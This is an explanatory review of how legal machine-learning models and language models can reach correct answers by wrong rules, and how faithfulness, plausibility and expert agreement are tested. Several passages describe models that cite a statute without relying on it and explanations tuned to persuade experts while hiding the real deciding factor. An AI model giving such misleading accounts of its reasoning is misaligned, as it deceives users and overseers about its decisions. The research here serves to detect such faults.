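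A network that has learned one condition makes 500 errors. With two conditions it makes 200, with three 75, and with four 25. Twenty-five errors in 2,400 cases is an accuracy of 98.95%, very close to what the networks achieved. Training changes a network to reduce its errors, and learning a fifth condition would remove only about 19 more. Training on this data therefore did almost nothing to make the networks learn about age or distance.

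In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software, then ran it again with 50,000 training cases. They also trained networks on cases in which each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for networks with one hidden layer, averaged over 50 runs. Deeper networks scored similarly.

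| Training cases | Ordinary test | Test with one failed condition | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 2,400 with one failed condition | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000 with one failed condition | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

After training on 2,400 ordinary cases, the networks did no better on the distance test than a program that accepts everybody, which would score 50%. On the age test, accepting everybody scores 42.5% and refusing everybody scores 57.5%, so the networks, which scored 52%, had learned very little about the age condition. They scored 72% on the test with one failed condition. A network that knew four conditions perfectly and ignored two would score 83%, so these networks must have learned some of the other four imprecisely as well.

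With about twenty times as much data, the networks improved but still scored only 64% on the distance test, compared with 99.8% on the ordinary one. A network could score about 99.8% on the ordinary test while ignoring age and distance completely, because only about 1.4% of random applicants in the replication's data meet all four other conditions. Only 3 in 16 have paid enough contributions, for example, and only 3 in 10 have little enough capital.

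### A faithful report of a legal error

For example, a woman of 70 who has paid all five contributions, lives in the UK and has £1,000 in capital does not qualify if her husband is an out-patient at a hospital 10 miles away. The benefit covers visits to an out-patient only when the hospital is at least 50 miles away. The 1993 networks accepted every case in the distance test, so they would have accepted her claim.

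A faithful explanation of that decision would attribute it to her marriage, her contributions, her low capital and her presence in the UK, and hardly at all to distance. This would accurately describe the network's reasoning, but that reasoning is legally wrong, because distance is the one fact that should decide her case. An official who remembers the sixth condition could catch the mistake, but anyone else would see four sensible grounds for paying her.

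If the hospital were 80 miles away, she would qualify. The network would pay her for the same four reasons, and the explanation would hardly change. The decision would be correct, the explanation faithful and the reasons plausible, but the network would still be applying a rule that is not in the law. A more faithful explanation would not fix this. An explanation that cited the 80 miles would sound better to a lawyer, but it would give a false account of the network's decision.

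### Testing one condition at a time

Steging and colleagues turned Bench-Capon's test cases into a general method. The developer first checks that the model is accurate enough on ordinary cases to be worth examining. Experts then design sets of cases, each of which the model can get right only if it has learned one particular element of the rule, and the developer measures the model's performance on each set. Steging and colleagues compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check each component of a program separately. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any kind of model.

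When a test shows that a network has missed a condition, changing the training cases can often fix the problem. In 1993 Bench-Capon retrained the networks on applicants who failed only one condition each. The networks with one and two hidden layers then scored about 98% on new cases of this kind, but the third never scored much above 80%. The repaired rules were still too lenient. Women qualified at 45 and men at 50, and at 40 miles visitors of both in-patients and out-patients qualified. In the replication, the same change raised the distance score from 50% to 86% with 2,400 cases. With 50,000 cases, the age thresholds were correct, at 60 for women and 65 for men.

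This repair slightly lowered accuracy on the ordinary test, from 99.0% to 96.1% with the smaller training set. A developer who compared the two networks only on ordinary cases would have kept the one that ignored distance.

The networks could learn both the age and distance conditions. When Steging and colleagues reduced the benefit to these two conditions and removed the irrelevant numbers, networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases scored about 98% or more on every test. With only two conditions, an applicant who fails the one being tested can fail at most one other that could hide that failure.

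Real case records are smaller and messier than this. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij tried the method on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Legal experts had modelled the article as 32 yes-or-no factors that feed into five issues, and the verdict is a violation only if all five hold. After training on 5,000 generated cases, the networks' worst score on any issue was 93 (0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect). Training on cases that failed a single issue raised this to 98, and the ordinary score also rose slightly, from 99.5 to 99.9. The benefit was greatest when training data were scarce, and it persisted when facts were missing and when up to about 30% of them were wrong.

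### Liability without imputability

The 2021 experiments also covered a real rule, the duty to repair damage in Dutch tort law. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, by Steging, Renooij and colleagues, gives an English text of the rule's two articles in the Dutch Civil Code, 6:162 and 6:163. People who commit an unlawful act must repair the damage only if the act is imputable to them. An act is imputable to them if it results from their fault or from a cause for which they are answerable by law or common opinion.

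Ten yes-or-no facts describe each case, so there are 1,024 possible cases, and 112 of them create a duty to repair. Networks trained on all 1,024 learned the rule almost perfectly. Networks trained on only 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possibilities, still scored between 98% and 99% on ordinary tests.

Steging and colleagues tested the networks on 128 cases in which liability depended only on imputability. The act is legally imputable in 112 of these cases, so a network that always imposed liability would score 87.5%. The networks scored between 91% and 94%. According to the paper, the networks with three hidden layers wrongly imposed liability in 87.5% of the cases without imputability, but their reported accuracy of 91.45% implies about 68%. At either rate, these networks would usually have imposed liability on a defendant whose only defence was that the act could not be imputed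 to them.

The ordinary test could hardly have revealed this, because a network that applied every part of the rule except imputability would be wrong in only 16 of the 1,024 possible cases. On a test with equal numbers of liable and non-liable defendants, like the one in the experiment, it would be right about 99% of the time.

### What SHAP and LIME revealed

Dedicated test cases take expert work, so standard explanation methods would be useful if they could find the same faults. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP and LIME to the welfare networks. They averaged SHAP's attributions over 500 ordinary cases and found that 120 individual LIME explanations were consistent with those averages.

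For networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP would have revealed the problem to anyone who knew the benefit's conditions. Sex and patient type were not among the 20 most influential features, and distance had about as much influence as the irrelevant numbers.

When the networks were trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, SHAP gave high influence to both distance and patient type. The list of important features now looked right apart from sex, which matters only for applicants between 60 and 65. But these networks scored only 64% on the distance test. They used the correct facts in the wrong way, and the attributions did not show this.

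SHAP did not misdescribe the networks here, but an average share measures how strongly a feature moves the output, not whether it does so in the right cases. Distance would also have a large share in a network that switched at 20 miles instead of 50. Explanations of single cases can mislead in the opposite direction. One network correctly accepted a woman whose husband was an out-patient 74 miles away. SHAP and LIME attributed little influence to distance and patient type in her case, although the average over 500 cases was high.

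Bench-Capon had run into a similar problem in 1993 with a cruder method. It trained a network in reverse, with the decision as the input and the applicant's facts as the outputs, and treated any output far from 0.5 as important. Marriage scored 0.995, but distance scored 0.56 and patient status 0.409, because eligible people can have any value of either as long as the combination is right. Two of the irrelevant variables ranked above sex.

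Plotting the network's output against distance, separately for in-patients and out-patients, does reveal the fault. Bench-Capon drew such plots by hand. But someone has to know beforehand that distance and patient status have to be considered together, and that the line should jump at 50 miles.

### How far the results carry

These networks were tiny by current standards, with 12 to 37 hidden units, but the mechanism does not depend on their size. Any method that learns by reducing its errors will improve little by learning a condition that rarely changes the outcome in its data. Steging and colleagues report that other learning methods also had difficulty with the welfare data. One program that searched for associations between facts had trouble with the distance condition, and another produced an accurate set of rules that omitted contributions altogether. A third did much better after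 an expert explained six of its mistakes, and ended with only a slightly inaccurate distance threshold.

It is less clear how often real data have the same flaw. Steging and colleagues call the ordinary cases more realistic because the experimenters controlled so little about them. Bench-Capon suspected the opposite, because people tend to claim a benefit only when they have some chance of getting it, so those who are refused may fail only one or two conditions. If so, an agency's past claims would be better training material than the ordinary cases. The problem would arise if the agency instead trained a network on a broad population and then used it on actual claimants. In the replication, the accuracy of networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases fell from 99% to 72% when every ineligible applicant in the test failed just one condition.

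Hunter objected in 1999 that Bench-Capon's networks had little to do with law, because their cases came from rules that somebody had already written down. Verheij, in a commentary that predates the replication, concedes that the networks could not respond to new circumstances, landmark precedents or the values that guide decisions. But this makes the result more worrying for law, since the networks failed on a problem much simpler than most legal ones. Verheij also concludes from the experiment that a set of past decisions does not determine the rule that produced them.

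Dedicated tests therefore depend on knowledge from outside the data. If someone can write down the whole rule, there is little need to learn it from cases, and Steging and colleagues acknowledge that a system built on the explicit rule would do better than their networks. But a tester needs to know only part of the rule. A caseworker who knows that nearby out-patients do not count, but cannot state the other five conditions, can take a correctly paid out-patient claim, change the distance to 10 miles and see whether the network still approves it. A condition that nobody thinks of will still go untested.

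### Tests on language models

Language models can also get correct answers from a wrong rule. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) tested seven models on puzzles about witnesses. The models were told to believe a witness unless there was testimony that the witness was lying. If Alice says the train is late and Bob says Alice is lying, Alice is not credible. If Charlie then says Bob is lying, Alice becomes credible again. In a chain like this, the first witness is credible whenever the number of witnesses is odd.

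GPT-4o did fairly well on odd chains, even long ones, and badly on even chains of four or more. Its written answers suggest that it tended to treat the first witness as truthful and reject the accusations for lack of further evidence. This gives the right answer for every odd chain, so a test with only odd chains would have made GPT-4o look competent, just as the ordinary welfare cases did for the networks. These models date from 2024, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, already solved all 75 chains it received and 91.6% of 262 branching puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed.

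In real law, a natural check is whether the model relies on the right statute. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, gave four models 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar examination, each with a verified answer and a verified governing provision. Liao prompted the models to reason step by step but did not ask for citations, which they mostly supplied anyway. In criminal law, 24.0% to 42.4% of responses gave the correct answer without citing the governing provision, and 15.2% to 21.7% cited the provision but got the answer wrong.

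A missing or incorrect citation does not prove that the model used the wrong rule. It may have applied the right one and misremembered the article number, or reached the answer by eliminating the other options. In another test on civil law, Liao told the models they could omit article numbers they were unsure of. For three of the four models, the share of responses with a citation fell to about 5%, from between 71% and 90%, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so the citations apparently contributed little to the answers.

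*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested this dependence more directly. The experimenters kept the facts of each case fixed, replaced the named legal authority with an unrelated one, and read the model's developing verdict from its internal activations. When required to name the governing authority, seven open-weight models named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of their responses. Replacing it changed the verdict in only 0% to 21.7% of cases on CaseHOLD, a benchmark drawn from US court decisions, and in 30% to 76.7% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court. The gap persisted in larger models and in a model designed for legal reasoning.

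These figures are good evidence that a cited statute may not have produced the verdict. They are weaker evidence that the verdict followed a wrong rule, because a model that had learned the right statute could reasonably ignore an irrelevant substitute. Neither this study nor Liao's included the most capable current models, whose rates may differ.

Changing the facts of a case avoids the ambiguity. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) proposes testing language models with two kinds of edits. The first kind alters something legally relevant, such as the defendant's mental state, the severity of the harm or an applicable exception, and should change the model's reasoning. The second alters legally irrelevant details and should leave the reasoning unchanged. A model that ignored imputability would fail on the first kind, and one that relied on irrelevant details would fail on the second. A lawyer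 can write these edits by knowing whether a particular change matters, without needing a formula for the whole area of law.

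## Plausibility to legal experts

Lawyers can test a model by editing the facts of a case or by checking whether its explanation gives reasons a lawyer would recognise. An explanation of a legal decision is plausible if it agrees with experts' reasons. Some researchers measure this by having an expert mark the passages that matter in a case and counting how many also appear in the model's explanation. Others show the extracted passages to an expert and ask whether they support the decision.

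Most of this research uses judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The judgments are public, and each sets out the facts in numbered paragraphs. Researchers can therefore train a model to predict the outcome from the facts and then examine which facts it used.

### Paragraphs that a lawyer marked

In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) had a lawyer with experience of the Court mark the relevant paragraphs in 50 cases. Each of their models selected about 30% of a case's paragraphs and used them to predict which of 40 Convention articles the applicants had accused the state of violating. To score a model, the researchers took as many of its highest-ranked paragraphs as the lawyer had marked in each case and calculated the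 share that the lawyer had also marked. The best model scored 53.6%, compared with 35.1% for a random selection.

Some of the mistakes were easy to understand. The models treated any mention of a medical examination as support for a complaint of torture, and any mention of an appeal to a higher court as support for a complaint of unlawful detention.

The score is an imperfect measure of plausibility. The lawyer marked every relevant paragraph, but said that some of them would often be enough to justify an allegation. A model could therefore miss half the marked paragraphs and still convince a lawyer. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledged that only a human review of the extracted passages could settle this, and that they lacked the resources for one. Predicting allegations is also easier than predicting judgments. A paragraph about a beating in police custody suggests an allegation under the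 prohibition of torture, whether or not the Court finds a violation.

### Cues with no legal meaning

In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) found one reason why models and lawyers rely on different things. An older dataset of the Court's cases labelled each one as a violation or a non-violation, and it counted inadmissible cases as non-violations. About 2,600 of its 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning the Court had rejected them on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline, without examining the complaint.

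Almost all the inadmissible cases opened with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases this information is in a separate section, which the dataset left out. The word "represented" therefore revealed the label, and adding it to the facts of a case with a violation reversed the model's prediction. The paragraph numbers also revealed the label, because the omitted section contained the first few numbered paragraphs of admissible cases. When the researchers deleted the numbers from the test cases, the model's F1 score fell from 81 to 51.

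They then tried to make the models ignore such cues. They removed the paragraph numbers from the training data, and a specialist in the Court's case law picked out the words with no legal relevance from a list of predictive words. They also trained auxiliary networks to predict, from the model's internal representation, which of these words a case contained, how long the text was and which state was the defendant, and rewarded the model for making these predictions fail. The table shows the percentage of top-ranked paragraphs that an expert had also marked.

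| What the model predicts | Random selection | Original model | Model trained to ignore the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there was any violation | 28.2 | 29.7 | 34.5 |
| Which articles the applicant invoked | 36.7 | 39.1 | 44.8 |
| Which articles the state violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Which of the invoked articles the state violated | 36.7 | 41.4 | 44.9 |

The original model predicted violations with an F1 score of 81, but it chose the expert's paragraphs barely more often than chance. Training it to ignore the cues brought its choices closer to the expert's with almost no loss of accuracy. The gains are modest, since each figure has a standard error of about three points and even the best model disagreed with the expert on more than half of the paragraphs. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the models had partly switched to other, unidentified cues.

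Some misleading cues in the statement of facts are very hard to remove, because the Court's staff finalise it only after the judges have decided. The selection and wording of the facts may therefore already reflect the outcome.

### Strong scores and an unconvinced expert

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found that only 652 of the 3,549 non-violations in the older training set were real, and that most of the rest were inadmissible cases. They replaced the data by collecting the Court's English-language cases again and filtering them with a lawyer's help, which left 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. They took 1,573 of each kind and trained a classifier based on LEGAL-BERT, a small language model trained on legal texts. The classifier's F1 score was 0.77.

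Two methods, MaRC and ISR, extracted the passages behind the classifier's predictions. MaRC gives every word a weight between 0 and 1 and blanks out the words with low weights. It adjusts the weights until the remaining words preserve the prediction and the blanked-out words no longer support it, while keeping the selection short and its words together. ISR scores the words with seven methods, including LIME, attention weights and random numbers. For each case, it keeps the set of passages whose removal changes the classifier's output most.

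Two lawyers then took part in a test on ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. Expert A, who knew which article was at issue and how the Court had ruled, read the facts and marked the passages that supported a violation. Expert B received the passages chosen by expert A, MaRC and ISR, without the surrounding text, and judged whether the passages in each set together supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to conclude that there was one.

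| | Random | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Classifier's F1 score on the passages alone | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Cases in which expert B answered no to both questions | not tested | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC did far better than random selection on both faithfulness measures, yet expert B usually found its passages neither supportive nor sufficient. A lack of text doesn't explain this, since expert A's passages were much more often sufficient despite containing fewer tokens (words or parts of words) in total, 3,959 compared with MaRC's 5,183. Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's grounds for predicting violations differ substantially from those of legal experts.

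### Bad grounds or broken passages

This conclusion assumes that expert B rejected the passages for their content, but many were fragments with hardly any content. In *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat, ISR's passages included "the neighbours . 11 . on 5" and "gift . b . annulment". Expert B called them random words. One of MaRC's passages from *Vassallo v. Hungary*, a child-abduction case, clearly stated the complaint, but another ended at "on the grounds that" and left out the grounds. Expert A, by contrast, had marked whole paragraphs or long uninterrupted parts of them.

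The extraction method may therefore be at fault. When a language model processes a word, it also takes in information from the surrounding words, so a high weight on a fragment may come from the clause around it. The classifier could have relied on a relevant fact even though the method extracted only part of it.

But the fragments might also be accurate. Of the 25 that ISR extracted from *Malayevy*, 14 contain a paragraph number, usually followed by the first word or two of the next sentence. Santosh and colleagues had found that one of their models relied on paragraph numbers, and that another gave high weight to the beginnings of sentences, perhaps as a way of counting them. If the new classifier does something similar, "11 . on 5" is a faithful report of an absurd reason, and tidier extraction would hide it. Rerunning the classifier without the paragraph numbers would help to decide between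 the two possibilities.

The faithfulness scores are also less impressive than they look. MaRC has an advantage on sufficiency and comprehensiveness because it adjusts its weights to improve almost the same quantities. When the classifier received only MaRC's passages, its F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.58, which suggests that the classifier often changed its prediction. Namazov and colleagues also ran a remove-and-retrain test. To remove the effect of passage length, which differs between the methods, they deleted the same share of top-ranked words for every method, trained a new classifier on the remaining text, and measured how far its performance fell. Attention weights did best on this test, and ISR beat MaRC. If passages can be faithful by one measure and not by another, an expert's rejection of them cannot show what the classifier relied on.

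The design of the expert test adds further uncertainty:

- With ten cases, seven failures are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%, so the difference between seven and nine means little.
- The machine's passages were in lower case with odd spacing, so expert B could easily tell them from expert A's.
- MaRC explains whatever outcome the classifier predicts. If the classifier wrongly predicted no violation in one of the ten cases, expert B would have been right to reject the passages as support for a violation.
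- Expert A knew that there had been a violation and looked for facts that supported it. A lawyer who did not know the outcome might have chosen differently, and might have included facts in the state's favour.

The study shows that these two methods, applied to this classifier, rarely give a lawyer anything usable. The two earlier studies better support the stronger claim that such models rely on different facts from lawyers. They compared whole paragraphs, so broken sentences cannot explain why the models and the experts chose differently.

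### Language models as judges

Expert reviews are expensive, and even this one cost thousands of euros. Namazov and colleagues therefore asked three open-weight language models, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, expert B's two questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

The best result was Llama's kappa of 0.40 on whether the passages were sufficient, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. Gemma scored −0.03 on the same question and −0.23 on whether the passages supported a violation. Showing the models examples of expert B's answers raised Gemma's scores but lowered Llama's. With only 30 sets of passages, most of the intervals include zero. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models could do.

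Other studies suggest that how closely a model's judgments match those of legal experts depends heavily on the task. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked machine-written answers to a Polish legal examination. Although it had the criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave much higher marks than the examining committee and overlooked many of the weaknesses the committee noted. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) describes a narrower task, in which the model checked whether an answer covered each legal issue in a list and reached the right conclusion on it. On 44 problems, Gemini and GPT models agreed well with licensed Korean lawyers, while weaker open models did not. In *AppellateGen* (2026), which tests models on writing appeal judgments, a model's ratings on 50 cases correlated with those of four legal experts at between 0.45 and 0.77,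 depending on which quality was rated.

A judge model can also rank explanations correctly while misjudging how good they are. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) covers model-written reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Different judge models ranked the experimental settings similarly but gave them different absolute scores. A developer may be able to rely on such a model to choose the better of two systems, but still needs a lawyer to assess whether a system's reasons are good enough for legal experts.

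### Whether lawyers agree with each other

All these comparisons treat one expert's view, or one panel's, as the standard. In 2022 Santosh and colleagues pointed out that agreement between several experts would be a natural upper limit for a model, but they knew of no study that had measured it. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) then measured this agreement in *From Dissonance to Insights*. They asked two specialists in human rights law to read the same 40 cases, predict the outcome for each article that the applicant had invoked, and highlight the text that supported their prediction.

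Agreement between the two specialists, measured by kappa, averaged 0.24 across 76 combinations of case and article and never exceeded 0.56. Agreement between six models and one or the other specialist was between 0.09 and 0.12. The models agreed with the specialists less than the specialists agreed with each other, but a realistic target for the models was about 0.24 rather than 1.

Some of this disagreement came from the task rather than the law. The Court's database often omits an applicant's secondary complaints, and the specialists' kappa for these complaints was 0.09, compared with 0.28 for the others. Kappa was also low (0.15) for the right to a fair trial, which combines many separate guarantees, because nobody had told the specialists which guarantee was at issue. More precise instructions would probably have increased their agreement.

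Experts who choose the same passages may still disagree about why they matter. The specialists reported that they might have picked the same facts but interpreted them differently. In *Vassallo*, for example, two lawyers could both highlight the Hungarian constitutional court's decision to suspend the children's return. One might see it as a harmful delay and the other as proper care for the children. A measure of overlap would record perfect agreement, even though the lawyers would be arguing for opposite outcomes.

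Lawyers who disagree about which facts matter can still agree on the result. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) found that the Court's judges divided on only about 7% of 17,604 combinations of case and article. When a seven-judge chamber divided, usually only one judge dissented. This agreement doesn't show that the judges would highlight the same paragraphs, because they deliberate together and many cases follow settled case law.

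The amount of disagreement also depends on how hard the cases are. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo et al., 2026) studied passages from French judgments that might apply an article of the Civil Code without naming it. Two legally trained annotators agreed on 66.6% of 1,015 passages, a kappa of 0.33. But the researchers had deliberately chosen passages that a strong model could get wrong. In a control sample of 100 passages that the model had rejected, the annotators disagreed on only two. In the main sample, the annotators disagreed on a third of the passages, and these accounted for two thirds of the best system's false positives. An error rate based on one official answer therefore includes both clear mistakes and answers on which lawyers disagree.

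One way to handle disagreement between experts is to have them discuss it and settle on a single answer. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024) used this approach but acknowledges that it may hide real differences between lawyers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) recommends accepting several valid explanations when a task is ambiguous. Expert B's task partly allowed for this, because a lawyer can accept that a set of facts supports a violation without having chosen those facts.

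Lawyers may disagree about which facts decide a case, but they mostly agreed that the fragments were not among them. While Namazov and colleagues were preparing their study, legal experts judged individual passages from an earlier version of the system. The majority found only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supportive. The experts' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR.

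### Plausibility as a target

Legal experts find nearly all the explanations that language models write for their own predictions convincing. In *PROSLEX* (2026), legal experts rated how well explanations fitted the Indian statutes that a model had predicted, and GPT-4's explanations averaged 3.91 on a scale from 0 to 4. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, three annotators gave most of the reasoning a 4 or 5 out of 5, but these ratings were essentially no help in predicting whether the model's prediction matched the Court's decision. The ratings varied too little to predict much, but a lawyer still could not have used the quality of the reasoning to spot the wrong predictions. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite several studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

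Developers could respond to unconvincing explanations by training models to produce convincing ones. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that this would be an ethical mistake. People explain things for purposes such as teaching, assigning blame and persuading, and persuasion serves the person giving the explanation. Someone who asks an AI system to explain a decision wants to understand how the system reached it, not to be persuaded that it is correct, even when it is. An explanation designed to persuade helps to hide mistakes that an honest explanation would help the user find. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the difference between the honest and the persuasive explanation to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie.

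An invented film review shows how an explanation can look both faithful and plausible but omit the word that decided the outcome: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." One part of a model selects the important words and passes them to a second part, which decides whether the review is positive. Developers have trained the first part to select the words that people would mark as reasons. Suppose the model has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and would call this review positive if the film were about Hawaii. People avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so the first part learns to pass on "disappointed" whenever it has seen "Iran". The second part receives only the word "disappointed", so the explanation looks faithful, even though "Iran" decided the outcome.

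Expert opinion cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, as *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also argues. But once an explanation is known to be faithful, an expert's surprise at the word "represented" is a good reason to investigate the model. Jacovi and Goldberg allow for this use of expert opinion, since they want people to understand the model's steps first and then judge for themselves whether those steps make sense.

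Their objection therefore applies to only some ways of raising plausibility. Santosh and colleagues found that their models used information about which state was the defendant, and trained them to stop using it. A developer could instead train such a model to display the paragraphs that lawyers mark. Its explanations would then no longer hint at the state, even if its predictions still depended on it. Either method could raise the agreement with experts, and the agreement score would not show which one the developer had used. A tester could find out by changing only the defendant state in the facts and running the model again.

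## Valid patterns that experts do not recognise

Models find real patterns that experts have missed, although people often conclude that a model is wrong when it relies on something no expert would cite. That conclusion is sometimes correct. For example, the word "represented" predicted the outcome of human rights cases only because the dataset left out part of some judgments.

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two complaints about machine-learning models. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can work through them. It is nonintuitive if people can see what the rule is but not why it should hold. The legal scholar Paul Ohm imagined a nonintuitive rule in which marketers use the fruit a person eats for breakfast to choose which shoes to advertise to them.

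In 1980, Winnie Taylor described a real credit scorecard that gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 points for the next two years. They could not get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. The rule is easy to apply, but it is hard to see why someone who moved last month should be a better risk than someone who moved three years ago.

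Readable models and methods such as SHAP address inscrutability, so they would show the 39 points clearly but leave the applicant just as puzzled. Selbst and Barocas add that restricting models to causal relationships would not help either, because the causes of human behaviour can be as strange as any correlation.

### Intuition as a bridge

People usually judge a description of a model by whether they can tell a sensible story about it. Selbst and Barocas think this often works well, because people know many things that are not in the training data. But intuition can supply a story for a false pattern too. Using LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a program that told wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background. While writing about this case, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow and had to look it up. They realised that the story would have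 been equally convincing with the other animal.

People can't tell by intuition whether a merely strange pattern is valid, so they fall back on a default. Computer scientists who inspect models tend to remove the obvious mistakes and keep everything else. Some legal scholars prefer the opposite default. Grimmelmann and Westreich imagine an employer's model that uses musical taste, which correlates with both job performance and membership of a legally protected group. They would presume that the model is using taste to detect group membership unless the employer can explain the link to performance. Selbst and Barocas reply that taste might instead reflect some unknown but legitimate trait.

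One proposal is to ask why the developers built the model as they did. Developers would record their aims, the limits on their budget and data, the outcome they chose to predict, the features they considered, the options they rejected, and the reasons for their choices. They would also record how staff use the output. For example, one lender might refuse everyone with a default risk above 50%, while a local credit union might send applicants between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. A lender could publish these records or keep them private until a court or regulator asked for them.

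Records of a model's development can show that a strange feature had a good purpose, or that the developers never checked it. But a careful team can document every step and still learn something false from its data, so the records cannot establish that the pattern is real.

### The missing premise

The inference from an expert's surprise to a model's error needs a premise that people rarely state:

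1. No expert recognises this reason.
2. Experts in this field would recognise any valid reason.
3. Therefore the reason is not valid.

The second line is plausible when the valid reasons are few and written down, as with the six conditions of the welfare benefit, but much less plausible when developers have chosen machine learning to find patterns too faint for people to notice.

A weaker version of the premise, that experts recognise most valid reasons, would make an unrecognised reason probably invalid. How probably depends on the field. Let *v* be the share of a model's patterns that are valid, *r* the share of valid patterns that experts recognise, and *a* the share of invalid patterns that experts accept by mistake. Then

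$$P(\text{valid} \mid \text{unrecognised}) = \frac{v(1-r)}{v(1-r) + (1-v)(1-a)}$$

Suppose half of the patterns are valid and experts mistakenly accept 20% of the invalid ones. If experts recognise 90% of the valid patterns, an unrecognised pattern has an 11% chance of being valid. If they recognise only 30%, the chance is 47%, which is so close to the initial 50% that their failure to recognise a pattern is almost no evidence against it.

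### Asthma and pneumonia

The standard example of a justified objection is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues reported that it had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Selbst and Barocas explain that people with asthma monitor their breathing and go to hospital sooner. Doctors consider them high-risk and treat them faster and more intensively, so they did survive more often.

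Some invented figures show why this is dangerous. Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, and that 10% of other patients die. If every patient with asthma gets intensive care, the records will show a death rate of 5% for them and 10% for the others, and an accurate model will rate asthma patients as half as likely to die. A hospital that used these ratings to decide who could go without intensive care would raise asthma patients' risk of death from 5% to 20%. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those records would contain the same pattern.

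Doctors caught the error because the model contradicted their knowledge that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead. Doctors have no firm expectation about skin cancer and pneumonia, so they could neither accept the pattern nor dismiss it. Yet it could have had the same cause as the asthma pattern, since people being treated for cancer see doctors often and may get help sooner. Experts can therefore judge a pattern much better when they have evidence against it than when they have never heard of it.

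### Patterns that people cannot see

Some useful patterns in photographs are invisible to people. Researchers have long known that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these changes alter patterns that really do help to predict what an image shows. Many researchers had treated such "adversarial examples" as a malfunction.

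They define a feature *f* as any function that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change *δ* that an adversary could make:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

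A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It predicts well on ordinary images, but an imperceptible change can reverse its meaning.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from by building a training set that looks wrongly labelled to people. For example, they might alter a photo of a dog imperceptibly until a standard classifier classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They did this for every image, choosing the new labels at random in one version. A new classifier trained on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photos. It could not have learned to recognise cats from the visible dogs, so it must have learned from the invisible patterns.

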